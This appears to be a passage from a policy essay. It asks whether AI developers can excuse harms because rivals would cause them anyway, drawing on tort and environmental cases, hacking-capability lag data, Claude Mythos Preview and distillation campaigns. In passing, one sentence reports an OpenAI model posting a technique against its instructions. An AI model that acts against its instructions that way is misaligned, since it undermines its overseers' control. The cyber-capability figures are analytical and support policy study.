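The entries about blame and repair are judgments that people could reasonably dispute. Blame depends on what a company knew, what it wanted and what else it could have done, so a reckless company can deserve blame even when its recklessness changed nothing. Repair doesn't always require blame. For example, someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window should usually pay for it.

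Step 5 of the defender's argument concerns only the decision to deploy. Even if that step is right, the company may still owe something to the people its product injures. In the third case, the careful company could release its system to prevent eight cases and set money aside for the ten.

However, a duty to compensate victims might drive the careful company out of the market if its riskier rival could not be sued. There would then be 18 victims a year, and none would be compensated. This is a reason to apply the duty to every company that serves the same customers. The concern carries little weight when the riskier rival is just as easy to sue.

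### Two fires

American courts faced overdetermined harm in its simplest form in cases about fires started by sparks from railway engines. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920), decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court, Jacob Anderson presented evidence that an engine had set fire to a bog near his land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before the arrival of one of the great fires that swept the region that day. The railway asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it was not liable if other fires, for which nobody was responsible, would have done the same damage.

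The judge refused, and the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed. The railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the loss. State law already made railways liable for such fires even if they had not been negligent, but the court thought its earlier reasoning would lead to the same result without that law.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927) involved two fires of about equal size, one from a locomotive and one of unknown origin. The fires merged and destroyed the plaintiff's property, which either would have destroyed alone. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. The judges reasoned that if two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other, the innocent owner would bear the loss.

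The Wisconsin judges also limited their rule. They were not inclined to criticise an exemption for someone whose fire merges with one started by lightning, and they thought a small fire might be so completely absorbed by a huge forest fire that it no longer counted as a cause. But the railway would have to prove that one of these exceptions applied. The judges found it morally certain that a person had set the second fire, though nobody knew who.

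An AI company that blames its rivals has a weaker defense than a railway that blames lightning, because rivals, unlike lightning, are also responsible for what they do. The forest-fire exception might help the company more. If a hundred million people have already downloaded a rival's dangerous model, a small company's slightly different version may not be identifiable as a cause of the harm.

The comparison fails because both fires in Wisconsin were burning, while the rival in the defender's argument is often hypothetical. If someone dies after following advice from the careful company's chatbot, the rival's chatbot had no part in that death, however likely it was to have given the same advice. The victim's family therefore has a stronger case than the property owner had.

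The other difference favours the company. The Wisconsin rule concerned wrongdoers, and a developer that tested its system thoroughly and warned its users may not have been negligent. Whether it was negligent would depend on its own precautions, not on its rivals' readiness to deploy. Liability would no longer depend on those precautions if legislators imposed the sort of strict liability that Minnesota imposed on railways.

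### Asbestos from more than one employer

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, faced a different obstacle. Several workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had wrongly exposed them to asbestos dust. Medical science could not show which employer's dust had caused the disease. Workers usually had to prove that a particular employer had probably caused their illness, so every employer could have escaped liability by blaming the others. The judges made an exception and ruled that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

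The next dispute was about how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament changed this rule for mesothelioma within months. As the UK Supreme Court summarised the law in 2011, each employer that wrongly exposed the victim to a significant quantity of dust is jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the full damages from any one of them.

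Suppose a careful AI company created 10 percent of the risk, a rival created the rest, and the damages are £1 million. Under the approach in *Barker*, the careful company would pay £100,000. Under the present rule for mesothelioma, a victim could collect the full £1 million from it, and it would then have to pursue the rival for the other £900,000. If the rival had gone bankrupt or had published its model anonymously, the careful company would bear the whole loss. Proportional payment is fairer to companies, but it requires victims to pursue every company to recover the full amount.

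The resemblance to AI is closest when investigators know that an attacker got help from a language model but not which one. Several companies might have wrongly released models that could have provided the help, and each could say it came from another company's model. For most lasting harms from AI, the uncertainty is about what would have happened without the model that was used. A chat record may show exactly which system gave the fatal advice. The company doesn't deny this, but argues that another product would have given the same advice.

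British judges have also been reluctant to extend the exception. In *Barker*, they noted that a year earlier the House of Lords had narrowly refused to make doctors liable in all medical negligence cases for merely making a bad outcome more likely. Bad medical advice from a chatbot looks more like a doctor's mistake than like exposure to asbestos dust, so a claimant in Britain would probably have to meet the usual standard of proof.

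### Coal from another mine

The fire and asbestos cases were about paying for damage already done. Two coal cases were about whether to permit something in the first place, which is closer to the decision an AI developer faces before a release.

After publishing an environmental review in 2010, the US Bureau of Land Management approved four leases that would extend the lives of two Wyoming mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau said the leases would not affect national carbon dioxide emissions, because power stations would get the same amount of coal elsewhere if it refused. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this a "perfect substitution assumption" and rejected it.

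The judges found nothing in the Bureau's records to show that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year, or do so at a similar price. They also found the assumption irrational in itself. Coal from elsewhere would cost more, as the Bureau had said, and power companies burn less coal when it costs more. A government forecast that the Bureau had relied on showed the country using 16 percent less coal in 2030 if prices were 52 percent higher.

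That forecast also shows how much harm nearly perfect substitution can leave. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing the leases would have raised prices by 10 percent and that coal use responds at the rate in the forecast:

10% × (16 ÷ 52) ≈ 3.1%

Other sources would have replaced about 84 percent of the coal from the two mines, so the country would have burned roughly 36 million tons less a year, compared with annual production of about 1.16 billion tons. By the Bureau's emissions figures, burning the other 16 percent would have produced some 60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

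The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases, because the law required the agency to examine and disclose the effects of its decision but did not forbid it from choosing a harmful option. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in environmental reviews, so a similar challenge might now be harder to win.

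The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019), in Australia, went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. A company that wanted to open a coal mine at Rocky Hill argued that if the mine was refused, steelmakers would buy from new mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, where environmental standards were often lower. Refusing the mine, it said, could even increase emissions. This is almost the same as arguing that a careful AI developer prevents harm by keeping customers away from careless developers.

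The chief judge, Brian Preston, found that the company had not proved this claim. Experts on both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, and other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. He also objected in principle that a hypothetical mine elsewhere cannot make a mine's unacceptable environmental impact acceptable, because the impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused".

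Both parts of this reasoning are weaker than they first appear. If other Australian mines would have supplied the coal, steelmakers might have burned about the same amount, which is also substitution. The objection of principle assumes that we can call a mine's impact unacceptable before asking what would happen without the mine, and a defender of step 5 denies that we can. The judge's principle makes more sense for an authority that has to apply a standard to each application in turn, because otherwise it could never refuse one while another applicant was waiting.

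The ruling changed less on this issue than its fame suggests. Preston held that the mine's effects on the landscape and community were enough to refuse it, and treated its emissions as a further reason. *The Gloucester Resources case*, an online guide to the litigation, calls the company's argument the "drug dealer's defence" and lists eight earlier Australian disputes in which courts or the federal government had accepted some version of it. The company gave notice of an appeal but dropped it, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Later in 2019, the state's planning commission followed Preston in rejecting the argument when it refused another large mine.

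Coal is also an imperfect model for AI. Losing a large coal supplier raises the price because other mines can't double their output overnight and extra coal costs money to dig up. A company with an existing AI system can often serve another customer cheaply, so a rival may replace a missing chatbot more completely than other mines could replace Wyoming's. But chatbots may differ greatly in how often they give dangerous advice, whereas coal of the same grade emits about the same amount per ton.

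In both coal cases and the Wisconsin fire case, the judges expected the party that pointed to another cause to produce evidence for it. The Bureau had to support its assumption with data, the Australian company had to prove that production would move abroad, and the railway had to show that a natural or far greater fire had made its own fire irrelevant. An AI developer usually doesn't need permission to release a model, so it can rely on the same argument without persuading anyone outside the company.

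## Whether rivals would cause the same harm, as soon and as widely

If an AI company had to prove its claim about rivals, as the coal company in New South Wales did, it would need to show that a rival's system could do the same damage, would arrive at about the same time and would reach the same people. Outsiders learned a good deal about timing during 2026, mainly from tests of hacking ability. They know much less about how many people would switch to a rival, which matters more than timing for several kinds of lasting harm.

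### What attackers would have to know and do

Williams and colleagues argue that when a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company that relaxes its own protection against misuse still raises the total risk unless attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Much the same conditions apply to a company deciding whether to release a model that attackers could misuse.

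Williams and colleagues call the condition about knowledge questionable. An attacker may pick a famous model over an obscure one that would help more, so a well-known company that weakens its safeguards can add to the harm even when a more dangerous model is already available. There is less reason to doubt the condition for skilled hackers than when the brief came out in October 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai published scores on hacking tests when it announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents. Someone acting alone on a grudge is less likely to follow such news.

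The brief also questions whether switching is always easy, particularly from a closed model to an open one. Tse and colleagues agree that switching to the largest open models can be hard, because running and adapting them takes a lot of computing power and technical skill. But renting that power is cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of one long simulated attack at advertised prices. The attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to use only their own hardware may have to wait longer. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

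Williams and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Jones and others, think attackers probably gain something from combining models. Models can have different strengths. In Z.ai's own tests, for example, GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models at finding known software flaws but trailed two of them at turning flaws into working attacks. An attacker might search with one model and build the attack with another. The model released later would then add to the harm, even if it looked redundant.

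These ratings are the brief's own judgments and are not based on measurements. They may also differ from person to person, since a professional criminal may meet conditions that an amateur does not.

### People who are not looking for a substitute

Accidental harm, which grows with the number of users, is different because the people it affects were not looking for a dangerous system. One example Williams and colleagues give is "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot.

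A rival's product harms such a person only if he or she uses it. The rival does not have to match the latest model, because last year's chatbot can also give fatal advice, so for accidents it matters little how many months a rival is behind. The share of users who would go to the rival, written as s in the earlier formula, matters most. An office worker whose employer pays for a chatbot will probably get whatever replacement the employer buys. Somebody who tried one out of curiosity may stop using chatbots.

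The same person may also use a substitute differently. Someone who talks to one chatbot for hours every night, partly because it remembers earlier conversations, may be less drawn to a rival's chatbot without that history. But the rival's chatbot could also be more harmful.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The lead in general ability changes hands quickly among the largest closed developers. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, the top score among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. Google kept the lead for about three weeks the first time and two weeks the second.

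These leads were small. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than one point, and the uncertainty range around each score spans about ten points, so several companies may be at roughly the same level. Either way, a company that withholds an ordinary chatbot can expect another large developer to offer something similar within weeks or a few months, if one doesn't already.

Those rivals run closed models and keep safeguards of their own. Open-weight developers, whose safeguards people can remove, have been further behind:

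| Date of estimate | Source | Ability tested | How far open weights trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by July 2026 open models seemed to be catching up at hacking. Epoch's October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 does not show them catching up further, though the two organisations used different tests.

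It is unclear whether open models are further behind closed ones at hacking than at other things. Epoch's figures suggest that they are. But CAISI, the US government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a closed model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released only four months earlier. AISI's range also reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

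AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about anything other than hacking. It also says they do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The second warning matters here because an average lag describes steady progress, while a developer has most reason to hold back a model that is a sudden leap. Rivals may need longer than usual to match such a model.

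Lags of this size are large enough to change the result of the earlier example, in which the careful developer's system caused 10 cases of lasting harm a year and the rival would have caused 18. Suppose that customers would accept nothing weaker than the system the developer held back, and that the rival needs L months to match it. In the first year the rival then causes:

18 × (12 − L) ÷ 12

If the developer deploys, there are 10 cases. If it doesn't and rivals lag by four months, there are 12, so deploying prevents two. With a seven-month lag there are 7.5, so deploying adds 2.5. Deploying makes no difference to the total when the lag is about 5.3 months, which is within AISI's range.

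### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented test of this question began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and reports that over 40 more organisations would get access. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It hoped that defenders would find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

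Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview gave it grounds for concern. The model produced 181 working attacks in a test based on flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, where the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with tools they already had, and Anthropic's restraint gave less protection than the company suggested. But the clearest independent evidence of a jump in ability concerns carrying out attacks, which his objection doesn't address. AISI runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it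 estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

Anthropic estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. A week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

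Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close in cyber capability, though perhaps not equal. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could account for much of the difference. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack. Both simulations are easier than real attacks, because the attacker starts inside the network and nobody is defending it.

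OpenAI's release did not make the harm inevitable. Axios reports that OpenAI placed strict guardrails on the public versions of its models and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Two companies now had the capability, but neither was offering it freely to attackers. How much the release helped attackers depends on how well the guardrails held. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic said no company had safeguards good enough for a broad release of models this capable.

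### When open weights came close

Open-weight models approached Mythos Preview more slowly. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but CAISI found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

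On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of how reliably a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Anthropic had reported 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks of safety work before publishing them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The public could therefore download a model that matched Mythos Preview on that test a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

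That probably overrates GLM-5.3. Both companies tested their own models, and the top CyberGym scores are now so close that the test may no longer separate the best models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. If that lag is counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

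The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai meant to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no such control over the published weights.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by late May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, and found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 that the model had rated serious and confirmed about nine in ten.

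Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to its public dashboard (quoted in Openwall, 2026). In September the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among some 26,000 findings in Anthropic's records. Only about a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. By 11 November the number of fixes had risen to 217 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

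These counts rose by about one fix a day from late May to early September, and by about one every four days after that. The recorded total was therefore only around 200 when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. In September, maintainers knew of 2,096 flaws they still had to fix, which would take nearly six years at one a day.

The true number of repairs is higher than VulnCheck's count, which evidently leaves out many of the partners' repairs to their own products. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than VulnCheck counted in total. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, built on a less capable model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Schneier complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for outsiders to make sense of the data.

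The difference seems to depend on who does the work. Mozilla has paid engineers who can change its browser as soon as they learn of a flaw. Elsewhere, someone must first confirm that the flaw is real, contact the maintainer, and wait for a fix, which takes two weeks on average for the most serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The extra months therefore helped well-staffed organisations a good deal and volunteers much less, although many companies depend on the volunteers' code.

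These figures don't show how many attacks the delay prevented. Attackers might never have exploited a flaw that was repaired, and an unrepaired flaw may stay secret for years.

### When a delay prevents harm and when it only postpones it

Suppose a hospital learns in April that its records system has a flaw, which will take three months to repair. If attackers get a model capable of exploiting the flaw that same month, they steal and publish the records, and the patients never get their privacy back. If the attackers don't get the model until August, the flaw has been repaired and the attack fails. The four-month delay prevents a permanent harm, even though the model becomes available in both cases.

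If the hospital depends on an old machine it cannot replace for two years, the attackers publish the records in August instead of April. The patients get four more months of privacy, but the lasting harm is the same.

A delay that ends halfway through the repairs may achieve less than half the benefit. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker with the new model has a 20 percent chance of successfully using each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

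1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If defenders repair five of the flaws, the chance falls by only a quarter, to 67 percent. If they repair nine, it falls to 20 percent. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs, so a count of fixed flaws can make defenders look safer than they are.

Defenders also have to get each patch onto people's machines. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance says that a new patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for attacking anyone who has not installed it. Epoch AI has since tested this by giving GLM-5.3 Firefox security patches that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The months before such a model is public are therefore more useful to defenders than the same number of months after.

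People disagree about how quickly defenders can adapt. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos replies that a gang of extortionists can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. They may both be right about different defenders. A browser maker can send a repair to all its users within days, while a hospital may need permission and a spare machine before it can install one.

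Some harms do not depend on a flaw that can be repaired. A person cannot change her face to stop an AI model from making sexual images of her. If a method for making a biological weapon became public, better vaccines or checks on laboratory orders might help, but a few months would rarely be enough to put them in place. If such a harm would happen only once, a short delay postpones it without reducing it.

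Accumulating harm is a partial exception. If a system harms three people a month and a law will stop it on a fixed date, launching four months later spares 12 people even if nobody improves defences. But if the law also comes four months later, because legislators act only after seeing the harm, the same number of people are harmed.

The length of the delay depends on when attackers first get comparable help from anyone. If they could easily get around GPT-5.5's guardrails, Anthropic's restraint gave defenders about two weeks. If the guardrails held, defenders had almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and longer if that model was not comparable. Anthropic's own plans also limited the delay. By late May it intended to release Mythos within weeks, so it was never offering to wait until the repairs were complete.

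### Which harms a rival would replace

When the public can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds almost no harm. After August 2026, for example, another open-weight model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability would have given little extra help to attackers who could run either one, unless the two worked better together. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability cannot claim that its release adds so little, because it may be months ahead of the next developer. To measure a particular model's effect, investigators would need to find out which model attackers used and whether defenders could have fixed the exploited flaw before the next comparable model came out.

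Sexual images of people who have not consented fall between the two extremes. One company's refusal may not stop someone determined to make them, but someone acting on impulse in an app they already have open may not look for another tool. After a popular service blocks such requests, researchers could check whether victims report fewer images overall or whether the images just come from other services.

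Nobody should assume that substitution is high for bad medical advice or harm to mental health. Usage data from June 2026 could help measure it, because Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers after the government's order. If Anthropic and its rivals published their figures for those days, researchers could estimate how many people moved to a competitor, went back to an older Anthropic model or did without. The figures would cover only a short interruption for one company's customers, and researchers would also need comparable counts of deaths and injuries for each product.

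A company that leaks its users' private conversations exposes material that it alone may hold. A rival could have exposed the same secrets only if those users had confided in its chatbot instead and it had also suffered a leak. If both companies have good security, almost all the harm from a leak at one of them would not have happened otherwise.

The evidence is thinnest for biological weapons. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss compared that model with others at only one point in time, and AISI's lag figures apply only to hacking. AISI or a similar body could repeat AISI's comparison with biology tasks, using open models whose safeguards testers had removed and closed models without their usual restrictions. That would show how many months of delay a closed developer's restraint could provide. Public health specialists would have to judge whether anyone could build a useful defence in that time.

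## Whether a careful release speeds up rivals

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), three American security agencies concluded that by the middle of 2026 Z.ai had copied billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If the agencies are right, GLM-5.3 may have arrived so soon partly because American companies had released those models. The short gap would then be weaker evidence that rivals soon catch up whatever one company does.

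This objection is to step 3 of the defender's argument, that the careful developer's decision does not change what its rivals do. The critic can accept that rivals would eventually have caused the same harm and still object that the developer's releases bring it about sooner or make it more likely.

### When rivals' chances depend on the release

The earlier formula for once-only harm gave each rival the same probability of causing the harm whether or not the careful developer deployed. To drop that assumption, let q₀ be each rival's probability if the developer holds back, and q₁ its probability if the developer deploys. With n rivals, and a probability r that the developer's own system causes the harm:

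marginal probability = (1 − q₀)ⁿ − (1 − r)(1 − q₁)ⁿ

If q₀ and q₁ are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula. In the example with r = 0.05 and four rivals at 0.20 each, the developer added about 0.02 to the probability of harm. Now suppose that its release makes the rivals hurry, which raises each one's probability to 0.25:

0.80⁴ − 0.95 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11

The developer now adds more than five times as much, although its own system is no more dangerous than before. Even if that system were perfectly safe (r = 0), deploying it would add about 0.09.

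| Each rival's probability after the release | What the developer's decision adds |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.19 | About 0 |
| 0.20 (no reaction) | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 |

These inputs are only illustrative, but the result is very sensitive to them. The developer's contribution nearly doubles if each rival's probability rises by one percentage point, and almost disappears if that probability falls by one point. It could fall because a popular release may take customers and revenue from careless rivals, leaving them less money for their next model.

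With more rivals, there are also more companies for the release to speed up. When ten rivals didn't react, the developer added only 0.005. If its release raises each of them from 0.20 to 0.25, it adds 0.05, ten times as much.

Speeding up a rival can also cancel the benefit of a careful release when harm accumulates. In the earlier example, the developer with 10 million users prevented eight cases of lasting harm a year by keeping people away from a more dangerous rival. Suppose the rival is also preparing a product for 8 million people who use no AI yet, and this product will cause lasting harm to three in every million users a year, or two people a month. If the careful release prompts the rival to launch the product four months early, eight more people are harmed, as many as the careful release protects in a year.

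### Proof that it can be done

A company that knows a goal is reachable can commit money and staff that it might not have risked otherwise. A release gives rivals this knowledge, but so does an announcement. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it still published the results of its hacking tests, so rivals learned what such a model could do even though they couldn't use it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview at hacking, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Building a frontier model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before the announcement. The announcement could have affected the model's launch date or guardrails, but hardly its abilities. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's announcement, which is long enough for a company to change its plans, though the timing alone doesn't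 show that Z.ai did.

### Pressure to keep up

OpenAI has investigated whether its releases speed up other companies. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

The company also recruited forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as to its timing, publicity or sales method, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched the model in March 2023 without the further delay.

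These forecasts are some evidence, since OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its own launch might speed up a race. But the company did not say how large the predicted effects were, and it called its approach experimental. The prediction about a delay also can't be checked, because the delay never happened. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect, especially when people can easily try a new ability.

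A separate OpenAI analysis concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. This could happen even where the original product is not for sale. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China, so anyone there who sees what Claude can do and wants something similar is a potential customer for a Chinese company, and investors can see that demand too.

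Pressure may also make rivals less careful rather than faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave this way, a careful developer that takes the lead could make the companies behind it more dangerous. But the finding also supports the defender's case, because a careful developer that held back might become less careful once it was behind. A game between individuals is weak evidence about companies with boards, lawyers and reputations.

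### Published methods

Outsiders can sometimes trace a published method from one developer to the next. One example is the training technique that OpenAI's long-running model posted against its instructions. Contest entrants who used the technique cited it, and the contest measured the result. Companies seldom leave such a record, and if a rival keeps its methods secret, outsiders can't tell which ones it borrowed.

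A company can release a product without publishing how it built it, so this way of speeding up rivals is easier to prevent than the others. But if the company published none of its methods, rivals would also miss out on those that could make their systems safer. Some ideas would still spread. OpenAI's list of things that can speed up AI development included unwritten knowledge that passes between scientists.

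Open weights make it harder to separate a product from what rivals can learn from it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) lists gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among the models that Moonshot AI drew on for its own training. OpenAI's safety tests before releasing gpt-oss-20b did not measure how much the model would help another developer.

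### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A rival can distil someone else's model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Those answers give the rival good solutions, and sometimes the reasoning behind them, which would have cost much more to produce on its own.

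The most direct evidence that a release helps rivals comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That February, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected to learn something from the new model that it could not get from the old one.

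By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, for instance to help build training environments for its own models. A release can therefore speed up a rival that copies nothing, because it gives the rival's engineers a better tool.

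All of these campaigns targeted models Anthropic offered to the public. The company had observed no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which it had restricted. This suggests withholding a model protects it from distillation, although Anthropic could only report the attempts it noticed.

The safeguards matter most for lasting harm, and Anthropic says that they do not carry over to a distilled model. Its experiments also suggest that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. A developer could therefore keep r low by being very careful with its own customers, while its answers helped a rival build a capable model with few safeguards, which would raise q₁.

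Other American sources make similar accusations. The Taipei Times (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The three security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that it leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but they don't say how many months shorter.

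The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the agencies' own account R1 came out early that year. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. As written, the list is poor evidence of how much the original R1 depended on American models.

China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The American companies also have an interest in the dispute, since they compete with the firms they accuse and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The detailed account of MiniMax's switch is still hard to dismiss because it describes activity on Anthropic's own servers, but Anthropic has not published the records behind it.

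Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much time the rivals saved. If Anthropic had withheld Claude, the rivals could have sent more questions to other companies' models, and the agencies say they were already using versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok. The effect of one company's release is therefore the difference between learning from its model and learning from the next best, for as long as that difference lasts. Because the lead in general ability changes every few weeks, the effect may be small for an ordinary upgrade, but it could be large for a model far ahead of the rest.

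### A race in which care slows a team down

The best-known mathematical model of these pressures comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

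The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

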